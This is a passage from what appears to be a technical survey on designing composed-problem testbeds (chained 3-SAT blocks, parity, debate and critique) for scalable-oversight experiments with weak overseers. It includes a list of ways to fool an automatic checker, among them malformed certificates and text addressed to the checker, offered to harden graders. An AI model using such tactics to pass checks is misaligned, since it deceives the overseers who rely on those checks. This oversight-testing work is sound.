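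An overseer who knows the claimed input to a step can check that step without redoing the earlier ones. But a correct step with a wrong input still gives a wrong result, so checking only the last step doesn't show that the final answer is right.

*R-Horizon* (2025) links problems automatically. Its generator finds a number essential to the next problem, replaces it with a placeholder, and states how to calculate it from the previous answer. If the previous answer is 6 and the next problem needs 10, the solver is instructed to add 4. A model gets credit only if it answers every problem in the chain correctly. *Scheherazade* (2024) also chains problems backwards, so a solver can need information from a later problem to finish an earlier one.

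*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) shows that a chain of K steps fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K if each step fails with probability q and no later step repairs the damage. With q = 5% and 20 steps, the chain fails 64% of the time, as often as 20 independent blocks that must all be right.

In some chains, a solver can recover from an error. Suppose each block's bit selects one of two formulas as the next block, and the two formulas have unrelated bits. A solver that takes the wrong formula still has an even chance of getting the right bit from it. If the solver is 95% accurate on each block, its accuracy at the end of the chain levels off at about 91% as the chain gets longer.

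Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *ArbiGraph* when they converted one problem's answer into the next one's input, because rounding could turn a right and a wrong answer into the same input. In their design, the solver reports its earlier answers to a tool, which returns the next input. If a report is wrong, the tool returns an input with a different correct answer. With one-bit blocks, a different answer can only be the opposite bit, so a second error cancels the first and the chain has the same 56% accuracy as parity. Such cancellation is much rarer when a link carries all 20 values of a block's solution.

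### Trees, circuits and games

A tree combines blocks in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one answer remains at the root. In a circuit, a result can also feed several later steps, so one error can spread along several paths. The overseer can check any step from its inputs, which for parity means adding two bits. If two debaters disagree about the root, they must also disagree about at least one of the two results below it. With 20 blocks, the overseer can follow the disagreement down to a single block in at most five steps.

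*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes the iGSM generator, which makes grade-school word problems from a graph of quantities. The generator keeps the whole computation, so a program can check each step of a model's working. The experimenter can also select problems with a given number of operations.

A grader needs to know which steps depend on which. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026) graded step-by-step engineering solutions under three assumptions about these dependencies. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 7.19 when each step counted separately, 5.03 with the actual dependencies, and 4.29 when every step was assumed to depend on the one before.

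Games are another way to combine answers. In logic they are written as quantified formulas, which use "for all" and "there exists". "For every x there exists a y that differs from x" is true for true/false variables, because y can always take the opposite value. "There exists a y that differs from every x" is false, because y must be chosen before x. *Backdoors for Quantified Boolean Formulas* (2026) treats evaluating such a formula as a game between two players. One sets the "exists" variables and tries to make the formula true, and the other sets the "for all" variables and tries to make it false. The formula is true exactly when the "exists" player has a winning strategy (*On Proof Systems for #QBF*, 2026).

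An overseer can easily check one finished game, since every variable then has a value. But it covers only one sequence of opposing moves. A full strategy needs a reply to every possible sequence, and ten opposing true/false moves allow 1,024 sequences.

Blocks can serve as the end positions of a game. Two players take turns, with two moves each, and every move discards half of the remaining blocks. If they start with 16 blocks, one is left at the end, and its bit decides the winner. The task is to determine which player can force a win. To prove either answer, a debater needs certificates for only four blocks, one for each way the opponent might play, which is fewer than parity requires.

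### Many questions in one context

An experimenter can also put many small questions into one long text and score the model by the share it answers correctly. The overseer can check each answer against the part of the text for that question.

Length alone can make a combined task hard for models. In *Staying on Task* (2026), the best model, from DeepSeek, fell from 90.9% accuracy with about 4,000 tokens of tasks to 55.4% with 128,000. At the longest setting, it still got 96.1% of the arithmetic right but only 26.2% of the table transformations. In sorting tasks, models often produced a correctly sorted list of the wrong items, which suggests that they understood the task but misread the input.

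The difficulty of the small problems also affects how much combining them lowers accuracy. *REST* (2025) put several problems into each prompt. On grade-school problems, this lowered the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 by less than half a percentage point. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the same model's accuracy fell from 54.2% to 16.5%.

### Accuracy against chain length

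Researchers often compare a model's accuracy on a chain with the product of its accuracies on the separate problems. Hosseini and colleagues found that most models fell below this product even on pairs. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved over 80% of the competition problems in the MATH dataset but under 60% of the study's pairs of grade-school problems. Some models made mistakes on the first problem merely because a second one was present, while others solved the first but got the second wrong.

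Later benchmarks have longer chains. For *R-Horizon* and bug repair, the product in the table is the single-problem accuracy raised to the number of problems.

| Source and task | Model | One problem | Whole task (problems) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R-Horizon*, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 93.7% | 69.2% (5) | 72% |
| *R-Horizon*, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 92.3% | 29.2% (5) | 67% |
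| *R-Horizon*, AIME 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 87.3% | 24.6% (5) | 51% |
| Fang and colleagues, bug repair | Kimi-K3 | 82.0% | 43.5% (3) | 55% |
| Fang and colleagues, program proofs | GPT-5.6-Sol | 94.0% | 35.0% (3) | 83% |
| Golikov and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen3.8-27B | 98.4% | 31.3% (18) | 74% |
| Golikov and colleagues, mathematics | GPT-OSS-120B | 99.4% | 85.4% (18) | 90% |

One reason for the extra losses is interference. In the bug-repair tasks of Fang and colleagues, each bug shared a file with another, so one fix could disturb the code that another fix needed. Among the failed tasks whose bugs had all been tested alone as well, GPT-5.6-Sol had fixed every bug separately in all of its failures. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, had done so in only 8% of its failures, and its accuracy stayed close to the product.

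Independent blocks don't interfere in this way, but the workload can still lower accuracy. Golikov and colleagues arranged the same 18 problems as a chain, as a braid and as branches that split and rejoin, and found no consistent effect of the shape. In at least 78% of failed runs with the tasks listed in order, the first error was on a problem that had received its correct input. On mathematics chains, Qwen's accuracy on the first problem fell from 98.4% to 92.9%, even though that problem depended on no earlier one.

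Some of the apparent loss comes from grading. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models failed 33% to 48% of groups of mathematics problems despite solving the separate steps. A review attributed 22% to 29% of these cases to errors in grading or format. In *Relay-Bench*, Swayne (2026) joined 2 to 13 problems into each task. Only 50 of the 90 responses from three models contained a final answer that a program could read. The best model scored 43.3%, but the 95% confidence interval is wide (27% to 61%) because there were only 30 tasks.

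More steps do not always make a task harder. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, gave sixteen open-weight models chains of rules such as "if A then B". Most models still scored near 100% at 128 steps, but the correct answer was always "True", so a model could have scored 100% without using the rules. In *ChainWorld* (2026), which joins tasks on a computer desktop, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 24% of chains of two tasks, 4% of chains of three and 13% of chains of four. The samples were small, and *ChainWorld* does not treat length alone as a measure of difficulty.

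### Adding length and adding search

Combining problems makes a task longer when the work grows in proportion to the number of problems. The task also requires more search when each new problem multiplies the number of possibilities.

Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, built both kinds from the same programs. Two of their formats make the task longer. In one, the model carries out a series of operations in order and gets credit for the steps before its first mistake. In the other, it solves unrelated problems and gets the average score. The other two formats require search. The model sees the starting value, the final value and a shuffled list of operations, and must find an order that turns the first value into the second. Six operations have 720 possible orders, but a program can check a proposed order by running it once. In the hardest format,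 the list also contains operations that don't belong, and a model with 4 billion parameters got almost no reward.

Adding independent blocks makes a task longer without making any block harder to solve. Trying every setting of 20 separate blocks with 20 variables each takes about 21 million attempts, whereas a single formula with all 400 variables has 2^400 settings. To make the search harder, the generator could give each block four solutions and add linking clauses that allow only one combination of them. The solver would then face about a trillion combinations. The overseer could still check a complete answer by reading every clause, but a valid solution to one block would no longer prove that the block's bit is correct.

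Experiments on overseers who lack time can make the combined task difficult just by making it longer, but experiments on overseers who lack skill need small problems that the overseers cannot solve, or links between problems that require search.

### Iterated amplification

Oversight research has used composed problems since at least 2018, when Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested iterated amplification on them in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person splits a question into subquestions, copies of a model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. At first the model's answers are random, so it learns only what the person can answer alone. Once it can answer simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and the cycle repeats. A second model learns to imitate the person's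 part, so that the person has to do less.

The experiments used five algorithmic tasks and trained on instances that grew from size 8 to size 64:

| Task | Question | How it splits | Decomposer calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k rounds of the same shuffle? | Halve the number of rounds and apply the result twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined from other variables? | Look up its definition and ask for those variables' values | 6,000 |
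| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all binary strings that fit a pattern? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is one point in a network from another? | Ask for the first point on the way, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains a given point? | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then for that point's label | 20,000 |

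A hard-coded algorithm replaced the person. It received correct answers only to basic questions, such as where an item goes in one round of the shuffle, and the model had to answer the rest.

Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary training on correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, and used about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while amplification needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, or between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposer per task. If people had to supply the examples, amplification would save them a lot of work.

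Answers were slightly less accurate for each extra level of splitting a question needed, because several answers from the level below had to be right at once. The trained model was less accurate than the combined system it imitated.

The paper lists four simplifications:

- An algorithm split the questions, so the experiments do not show whether people can do this for real tasks.
- Every task had an answer that a program could compute, whereas the method is meant for tasks that lack one.
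- The model learned by imitating answers. In many important applications it would probably have to learn a reward function from them and then maximise it.
- The training questions already included all the necessary subquestions. In a realistic setting, the designer would have to arrange this.

The block testbed also comes already divided into blocks, so it is an easier test for methods that split questions than a task where someone must first find the parts.

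### The assembled block testbed

The basic version joins 20 independent blocks by parity.

- The generator makes 20 blocks to the specification in the previous section and numbers them. Each bit is a fair coin toss, so the parity is too, and neither final answer is more common.
- The solver submits 20 bits, 20 certificates and the final answer. It also submits the intermediate results of a parity tree, so that the overseer can trace a disagreement down to one block.
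- The overseer may look at everything but has time to check only one or two certificates.
- For debate, the experimenter makes a false final answer by flipping the parity. A debater who defends it has to misstate at least one bit or one addition.
- The experimenter grades every bit as well as the parity, which exposes errors that cancel. Running each block alone as well shows how much accuracy the solver loses through the workload.

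Parity suits the basic version because the final answer depends on every block and no short proof can establish it. If an experiment needs a short proof, the experimenter can switch to the balanced "and" rule or the 16-block game and keep the same kind of block.

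## Setting the difficulty and closing shortcuts

The two obvious ways to adjust the assembled testbed's difficulty are to change the number of blocks and the number of variables in each block. These settings alone don't show how much harder the task has become, or for whom, because the same formulas can have a different order of difficulty for a solving program, a language model and a person working by hand. Experimenters therefore have to measure accuracy at each setting with the participants they plan to use.

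### The hardness peak of random 3-SAT

The difficulty of random 3-SAT is usually set by the number of clauses per variable. When this ratio is low, a formula has many solutions and a solver soon finds one. When it is high, almost any choice of values leads quickly to a contradiction, so the solver can soon prove that no solution exists. Formulas in between take longest because the solver must follow many choices a long way before they fail. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) plotted the running time of MiniSat, a standard solver, in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* and found a sharp peak near 4.267 clauses per variable. At this ratio, a large random formula has an even chance of being satisfiable.

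The peak's position depends on the problem's size and form. *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance* (Franco, Doroc and colleagues, 2022) found the even chance at 4.8 for problems with only five variables. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) found a similarly narrow band for problems written as sentences. For some kinds of sentence, the band's position depends on the number of verbs as well as nouns, and experimenters have to find it by sampling random problems.

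In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published algorithms that refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the hardest 3-SAT formulas always take exponential time. This does not affect any testbed, because the best methods for the hardest formulas still take exponential time at any size that someone could write down. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) tightened the analysis of the Anthropic algorithm for formulas with one clause per variable, but the algorithm's proved bound still overtakes the best known methods only at about 2^420 clauses. The estimate for 3-SAT in general is far larger.

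The ratio of clauses to variables is a poor way to adjust difficulty in the block testbed, because requiring a unique solution pushes it to about six. That leaves the number of variables as the way to adjust difficulty within a block. Each extra variable doubles the search space but adds only about six clauses to check.

### Dials that reverse

Increasing some settings makes a task harder up to a point and then easier. In one puzzle by Xiong and colleagues, a school selects some of its graduates for a ceremony. The puzzle is easiest when the school selects very few or nearly all of them, because there are fewer possible selections. With 12 graduates, there are 12 ways to choose either one or eleven, but 924 ways to choose six.

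Xiong and colleagues also gave every puzzle a difficulty score based on its length, the number of unknowns and constraints, and the settings of its variables. In a test on five families of puzzles, accuracy fell as the score rose, with correlations between −0.82 and −0.98. The score was less informative across the whole collection, where GPT-5 solved 91.1% of the "normal" puzzles and 86.3% of the "hard" ones. In some families, the models did better on the hard versions.

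Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, found that adding clauses made a different kind of task harder, then easier. A small neural network had to learn from examples to predict true/false outputs that always satisfied a formula it never saw. It did worst at about two clauses per variable. With fewer clauses, the formula hardly restricted the outputs, and with more, it allowed so few that predicting them was almost trivial. This is difficulty of learning, which matters for weak-to-strong training and need not peak where search time does. The generator also divided the inputs into regions, each with its own formula. Changing the number of regions adjusted difficulty more predictably, since the task became consistently harder from one region to five.

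### Language models across the peak

Hazra and colleagues gave language models random formulas with at most ten variables, some worded as menus that had to suit people with different likes and dislikes. The models had to produce a solution or report that none existed. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 had high accuracy away from the peak, but it fell to about 10% near the peak. DeepSeek R1, whose written reasoning resembled a search with backtracking, was more accurate near the peak than the others were away from it.

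Accuracy on yes-or-no questions can be a misleading measure of difficulty. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, asked 12 models whether formulas with 75 variables were satisfiable. Most models scored close to 100% at 3.5 clauses per variable and close to zero from 5.0 upwards. But most of them answered "satisfiable" nearly every time, and the share of satisfiable formulas falls over the same range, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show a steep rise in difficulty. For the solver, the problems went from easy to hard and back to easy as clauses were added, and none of the models reproduced this pattern.

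To remove this effect, Zhang and colleagues paired each unsatisfiable formula with a satisfiable one, made by changing or deleting very little, such as one literal. A model got credit only if it classified both formulas in a pair correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" gives 50% accuracy but a pair score of zero, and guessing at random gives a pair score of 25%. With 25 or more variables, every model except GPT-5 was about 50% accurate, and pair scores were often below 20%. GPT-5 scored 79% at 25 variables and 35% at 50, although only about a fifth of its runs at 50 variables finished.

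In the block testbed, a preference for "satisfiable" would neither help nor hurt a model, because every block has a solution and the two possible answers are equally likely.

A formula that is hard for a solver may not be hard for a language model. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) compares two kinds of unsatisfiable formula with nearly the same number of clauses per variable. Both encode parity equations on a network. Formulas built on a ladder-shaped network have short proofs, but those built on a highly interconnected network require exponentially long resolution proofs. At about 60 variables, the solver Glucose hit 51 times as many dead ends on the interconnected networks. The three language models tested did not consistently do better on the ladders. Llama 3.3 did better by 20 percentage points and Mistral Large 3 by 17, but Llama 4 did worse by 32. Pooled over the three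 models, the difference was 1.7 points.

The factor of 51 overstates the contrast, because the models saw formulas with 12 to 30 variables, and at 24 variables the solver's gap was only about 3.5-fold. Another of Verma's results does not depend on this gap. Among the unsatisfiable formulas, random ones with six clauses per variable were the easiest for Glucose, yet the three models got only 27%, 2% and 0% of them right.

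### How people do

Franco and colleagues tested people on 3-SAT using a picture of light bulbs and switches. Each bulb represented a clause, and its three switches represented the literals. Participants had to decide whether some setting of the switches would turn on every bulb. The 24 participants each saw 64 problems, all with five variables and a limit of 110 seconds and 20 clicks. The researchers chose the problem size and time limit in a pilot, aiming for about 85% accuracy.

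Mean accuracy was 87%, individual scores ranged from 75% to 98%, and people took 60 seconds on average. A quarter of the problems had two clauses per variable, half had 4.8 and a quarter had seven. The odds of a correct answer near the threshold of 4.8 were about a fifth of the odds elsewhere. Given the overall mean, that means roughly 80% accuracy near the threshold and 95% elsewhere. People therefore showed a peak in difficulty near the threshold, which Zhang and colleagues did not find in language models.

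People spent longest on problems with seven clauses per variable, probably because there was more to read, but answered them more accurately than those near the threshold. Ranking problems by time therefore gives a different order from ranking them by accuracy. People were also less accurate on satisfiable formulas than on unsatisfiable ones, whereas many language models are biased towards calling a formula satisfiable. A small model may therefore be a poor substitute for a human overseer on these problems.

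Franco and colleagues ran similar tests on two other problems. In the travelling salesperson problem, people decide whether a route of a given length can visit every city. In the knapsack problem, they decide whether a set of items can reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. Accuracy was 85% on travelling salesperson problems with 20 cities and 40 seconds to answer, and 83% on knapsack problems with six items and 25 seconds. How close each problem was to its threshold explained 74% of the variation in accuracy between travelling salesperson problems and 47% between knapsack problems, but only 17% between 3-SAT formulas.

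Changing the number of items also adjusts the difficulty. *How Humans Solve Complex Problems* found that people did worse on knapsack problems with more items. People's performance also varies widely at a single setting. In the knapsack experiment of *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*, mean accuracy was 78%, but one participant scored 48%, no better than chance, and another 95%.

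### Four calibration curves

Before an oversight experiment, the experimenter can plot accuracy against the number of blocks for four conditions:

1. The strong model solves the whole task alone.
2. The overseer solves the whole task alone. The setting with one block shows whether it can solve a block without help.
3. The overseer checks one block. It sees a claimed certificate, which is correct half the time and otherwise has a single flaw, and decides whether to accept it.
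4. A person with a time limit does what the overseer did in conditions 2 and 3.

The third curve should be flat, because adding blocks does not make any one block harder to check. If it falls, the overseer is losing its place in a long text. The pair score of Zhang and colleagues is useful here because an overseer that accepts everything scores zero. The experimenter shows the correct and the flawed certificate for the same block at different times and counts a success only if the overseer judges both correctly.

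A setting is usable if the strong model can solve the task and the overseer can check only parts of it. The cut-offs are a matter of judgement, but for a parity task it is reasonable to require a score of at least 90% from the strong model. The overseer should score at most 55% alone and have a pair score of at least 90% for checking. If the experiment is meant to inform human supervision, people should meet the same two limits as the overseer.

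Suppose the strong model gets 99% of single blocks right, the overseer gets 70% right, and errors are independent. The parity formula from the previous section then gives these curves:

| Blocks | Strong model alone | Overseer alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 70% |
| 3 | 97% | 53% |
| 5 | 95% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 50% |
| 20 | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 72% | 50% |

The usable range is 3 to 11 blocks, so the basic 20-block version would be too long for this strong model. Measured accuracy may well fall faster as blocks are added, because the workload itself can lower it. The overseer's column also shows that the one-block setting matters, because an overseer that seems to have no relevant ability at five blocks still gets 70% of single blocks right. It could use that skill in a debate that has narrowed to one block.

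### How many tasks

The number of tasks needed to estimate an accuracy p within a given margin, with 95% confidence, is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

The product p(1 − p), where p is the true accuracy, is largest when p is 50%. At that accuracy, a margin of error of five percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 384 tasks. The same number of tasks gives a margin of three points if the true accuracy is 90%. To save effort, an experimenter can first run 50 tasks per setting to find the rough range, with a margin of 14 points, and then run 384 at the settings that look usable.

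Comparing two conditions with the same precision takes more tasks than measuring one. If each condition has its own 384 tasks and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is seven percentage points. Using the same tasks in both conditions usually narrows that margin, because an unusually hard task affects both.

These figures assume independent tasks. Running a model ten times on one task, or on ten rewordings of it, does not produce ten independent tasks. Answers from one person also tend to resemble each other. In the 3-SAT experiment of Franco and colleagues, individual scores had a standard deviation of six points, while chance alone would have produced about four. The variance was therefore about twice what chance would produce, so 384 answers collected at 64 per person give only about as much information as 190 from separate people. Recruiting more people and giving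 each fewer tasks reduces this loss. If one check takes ten minutes, 384 checks take 64 hours, which about 35 people could complete in just under two hours each.

### Ways to weaken the overseer

A smaller overseer model is the cheapest handicap to run. It can judge thousands of tasks overnight, and the experimenter can test several sizes. But a small model may also fail at things the experiment needs, such as checking clauses or answering in the required form. In Verma's study, gpt-oss-120b gave no readable verdict on 78% of formulas. The third calibration curve shows whether a model is too weak to be an overseer at all.

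Limiting time imitates the reviewer who has ten minutes to approve a program. The limit has to be short enough to matter. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* describes a knapsack experiment in which participants had five minutes for each problem of 10 to 12 items and almost never used all of it. For a language model, the equivalent is a cap on the length of its reasoning, which often results in no answer rather than a worse one. In Verma's study, the reasoning model Nemotron 3 Ultra reached its cap of 16,384 tokens on all 28 of the unsatisfiable random formulas for which it gave a verdict. The experimenter has to decide in advance whether to count an unfinished answer as wrong or as a guess.

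Withholding tools is the natural handicap for the block testbed because it leaves the overseer's reading and reasoning intact. A model without tools can still search in its written reasoning, as DeepSeek R1 did, so this handicap works best with a cap on the length of that reasoning. Human overseers must work in supervised sessions, since at home they could paste a formula into a solver.

Designers could also show the overseer only part of the task. With parity, hiding one block forces even a perfect reasoner to guess at chance, since the missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. This handicap does not weaken as models improve. However, it means the overseer lacks information, like the judges in the *QuALITY* debates. An experiment that tests how well the overseer follows arguments should show it the whole task and limit its time and tools, with the partial view as a separate condition.

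### Solvers, code and new models

A model that can run code will solve every block, so adding blocks barely makes the problem harder. The remaining errors come from copying formulas or bits incorrectly. If the overseer can also run code, it can solve the problem itself, and the testbed no longer tests oversight.

Larger blocks would not help much. The balanced formulas that slowed local search in Jia and colleagues' tests had up to 600 variables, and a block that size has over 2,500 clauses, too many for the overseer to check. Word puzzles are somewhat harder to solve with tools, because someone first has to translate them into a solver's input. When a solver is available, the puzzles mainly test that translation.

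Giving code only to the strong model can still be useful. Its accuracy then stays near 100% at any number of blocks, so the experimenter knows that its mistakes in a debate are deliberate or come from the debate itself. If an experiment needs the strong model to make honest mistakes sometimes, neither side should have code.

The curves also go out of date. On the puzzles of Xiong and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B solved 14.5% and its successor of similar size, Qwen3-8B, solved 65.5%. Replacing one with the other as the small overseer would change the experiment. In the earlier example, suppose the next overseer gets 90% of single blocks right and the next strong model 99.9%. The usable range moves from 3–11 blocks to 11–111, so only the 11-block setting is usable with both pairs. Every new model, token limit or set of tools therefore needs new curves. Old results remain comparable if the experimenter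 reports the measured gap between overseer and strong model along with the number of blocks.

### Tests for shortcuts

A shortcut lets a participant reach the right answer without solving the problem. It can make an overseer look more capable than it is, or make an oversight method look effective when the judge is relying on an unintended clue.

One test is to give the overseer everything except the clauses. In a debate task, the overseer sees the two rival submissions, with their bits, certificates and final answers, and has to pick the correct one. It should score between 45% and 55% on 384 tasks. If it does better, something about the format reveals the answer. The true submission may always come first, or the experimenter may have made the false one by changing only its final answer, which then doesn't match its bits. The false submission should instead contain a wrong bit, with the error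 carried through every later sum.

Guess rates need to be calculated at each difficulty setting, because dials often change them. *BeyondBench* (2025) generates 3-SAT formulas with 4 to 12 variables and 2.5 to 4.5 clauses per variable. A random assignment satisfies a random formula of m clauses with probability (7/8)^m, which is 26% at the easiest setting (10 clauses) and below 0.1% at the hardest (54 clauses). Part of any drop in accuracy between the two therefore comes from fewer lucky guesses. One correction is (accuracy − guess rate) / (1 − guess rate), which turns 56% on a parity task, where the guess rate is 50%, into 12%. *BeyondBench* also has a dial for skewing the signs of literals, but block testbeds should keep the signs balanced because of the sign leak.

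Statistical classifiers can find subtler clues. The experimenter trains a simple one, such as logistic regression, to predict a block's bit from easily counted features, then tests it on new blocks. Negating x1 wherever it appears gives an equally likely block with the opposite bit, so a feature that ignores the signs of x1, such as the number of clauses, cannot predict the bit. The useful features are how often x1 appears negated and which literals share its clauses. About 9,600 blocks give a margin of error of one percentage point, and generating them takes almost no compute.

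This test has to be run on single blocks. A classifier that got 70% of bits right would score 50% on the parity of 20, so the complete task would seem free of leaks. The leak would still matter once a debate narrowed to one block and the judge had to decide that block's bit.

A word puzzle can contain its own answer. Xiong and colleagues warn that in a puzzle about products on a conveyor belt, a clue may state the position of the product the question asks about. A program can search each puzzle for such clues before it is used.

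### Memorised tasks

Models may have seen a published testbed during training. To test for this, the experimenter generates tasks from new random seeds at the same settings and compares accuracy on the old and new tasks. Clearly higher accuracy on the old tasks suggests memorisation.

Fresh seeds do not help if the generator can produce too few distinct tasks. Xiong and colleagues generated 100,000 versions of a puzzle about who broke a vase. With three to five children, only about 3,300 versions were distinct, so new seeds would mostly reproduce old puzzles. With up to ten children, the number of distinct versions kept growing. Blocks with 20 variables and about 120 clauses have so many possible combinations that repeats are not a problem.

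A model can also learn the generator's patterns without memorising any particular task. Training Qwen2.5-7B on puzzles from 86 families raised its score from 14.5% to 66.0% on held-out puzzles from the same families. This gain may reflect genuine skill, but it shifts the curves, and an overseer trained this way is no longer the one the experimenter calibrated.

Verma's test separates familiarity with a formula's appearance from skill at solving it. The test formulas state that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing, which is impossible. Verma kept one standard version of each formula and made 15 others by renaming variables and shuffling the order of clauses and literals, which leaves the logic unchanged. Llama 3.3 got every standard version right but only 6.7% of the altered ones. Llama 4 got nearly all of both kinds wrong, so the test was uninformative for that model. Blocks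 should have random variable names and a random clause order from the start, and the experimenter can repeat the test by renaming the variables of a block that the model has solved. The block's bit then comes from the variable that replaced x1.

### Attempts to fool the checker

An automatic checker is a shortcut if it accepts wrong answers. Before the experiment, someone should try to obtain a pass without solving anything. For the block testbed, useful attempts include:

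- a certificate with 19 or 21 values, or with two values for the same variable
- a valid certificate for block 7 submitted as block 8
- a valid certificate next to a bit that contradicts it
- a final answer that contains both 0 and 1
- an empty submission, or one with text addressed to the checker

The experimenter can also tell a strong model to get as many passes as possible by any means, and then run a second, separately written checker on everything that passed.

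The checker must also recognise correct answers in unexpected forms. Mistral Large 3 scored only 38% on the satisfiable formulas in Verma's study, largely because it gave no readable verdict on 58% of them. Counting these as errors made the model look biased against answering "satisfiable", so results should list unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

### Symptoms, causes and repairs

| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
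|---|---|---|
| The strong model's accuracy stays flat as blocks are added | It is running code, or the combining rule tolerates errors | Search its logs for tool use; switch to parity |
| Accuracy is near 100% at one end of a dial and near zero at the other | The model always gives the same answer and the mix of correct answers changes | Balance the answers; score matched pairs |
| The overseer alone scores above 55% | The task is too easy, or a clue reveals the answer | Repeat without the clauses; add blocks if the score drops to 50%, otherwise find the clue |
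| The overseer accepts flawed certificates | Blocks are too long for its time limit or skill | Use fewer variables, allow more time or choose a stronger overseer |
| A classifier predicts single bits | The planting or stopping rule leaks | Adjust the clause weights and test again on new blocks |
| Accuracy falls when variables get new names | The model recognises a familiar layout | Randomise names and order in every task |
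| Accuracy is higher on published tasks than on fresh ones | The model has memorised tasks | Use new seeds and keep them private |
| Accuracy is well below the guess rate | The checker cannot read the answers, or the model reverses them | Count unreadable answers separately; inspect a sample by hand |
| Human scores vary widely at one setting | People differ in skill | Recruit more people with fewer tasks each |
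| A new overseer makes an old method look better | The overseer can now solve blocks alone | Redraw all four curves and reset the dials |

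## Testing whether a model can point out flaws to a weak checker

An overseer who has time to check only one or two certificates may do better with a critic, a model that reads an answer and names a specific flaw in it. The overseer then needs to judge only the criticism. To measure whether this helps, the experimenter must know whether the answer is wrong and whether the named flaw is real, because a critic can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason or persuade the overseer to reject a correct one.

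Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested model-written critiques of summaries of short texts. People who saw the critiques reported more flaws, but they might have accepted bad critiques. The researchers therefore asked writers to produce misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. People found the recorded flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The writers judged about the same share of all criticisms valid in both conditions, 73% and 71%. This check needed a person to invent every flaw and judge every criticism, but a program can do both in a constructed task.

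### Four tasks with automatic checks

Saunders and colleagues wrote such programs, which they call oracles, for four tasks. The oracles produce correct answers, decide whether an answer has a flaw, write critiques and decide whether a critique is valid.

| Task | Answer | Valid critique | Work needed to check the critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | The sum of two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Add that column, with any carry |
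| 3-SAT | A setting that satisfies a formula | A clause that the setting does not satisfy | Look up three values |
| Alphabetising | A list of words in order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order | Compare two words, or look for one |
| Reading comprehension | Answers to multiple-choice questions on a passage | A wrong answer and its correction | Read the passage with one question in mind |

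In their 3-SAT example, the model's answer sets nine variables, including a = false, f = false and g = true. The critic names the clause "(not g) or f or a". All three literals are false, so the answer is wrong, and the checker can ignore the other six variables and every other clause. The checker can reject an invalid critique just as quickly. If a critic names a clause containing "not a", the checker sees that a is false, so the clause holds. A critic could also make up a clause, so the block testbed should number its clauses and require critics to cite the number.

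In the block testbed, a valid critique refutes a certificate but not necessarily the bit it supports, because a certificate can have the wrong value for x9 and still have the right one for x1. To show that the bit is wrong, the critic has to present a correct certificate with the opposite value. The experimenter should score refuting the certificate and showing that the bit is wrong separately.

In 3-SAT, a patient checker can check an answer without a critic by reading every clause. Saunders and colleagues suggest a harder kind of problem, quantified formulas, which work like games. Suppose a model claims that a certain setting of 20 variables makes a formula true however an opponent sets 20 others. A critic can refute this with one reply from the opponent, which the checker tests by filling in all 40 values. Without the critic, the checker may have to try 1,048,576 replies. The formula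 has to be an "or" of "ands". If it were an "and" of "ors", as in 3-SAT, the checker could do without the critic by checking whether the first 20 values alone satisfy each clause.

### Generation, discrimination and critique

Saunders and colleagues measured three abilities on one scale, the accuracy of the answer that a model ends up with:

- Generation (G) is the accuracy of a single answer.
- Discrimination (D) is the accuracy after the model writes two answers and picks the one it rates less likely to be flawed.
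- Critique (C) is the accuracy after the model writes two answers and a critique of each, and the oracle's verdicts on the critiques decide which answer to keep.

They trained one model on all three jobs, so that the critic would know about any mistake the answering model knew about.

A short calculation shows how the measures relate. Suppose each answer is right with probability a, so that exactly one of two answers is right with probability 2a(1 − a). In that case, the discriminator picks the right one with probability r, and the critique of the wrong one is valid with probability h. The oracle never upholds a critique of a right answer, and if it upholds neither critique, a coin toss decides. Then:

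G = a

D = a + a(1 − a)(2r − 1)

C = a + a(1 − a)h

With a = 50%, a perfect discriminator or a perfect critic would raise accuracy to 75%. If r is 90% and h is 60%, discrimination gives 70% and critique gives 65%, so the gap between them is five points. When the gap is positive, the model can often tell which answer is worse without being able to show an overseer why.

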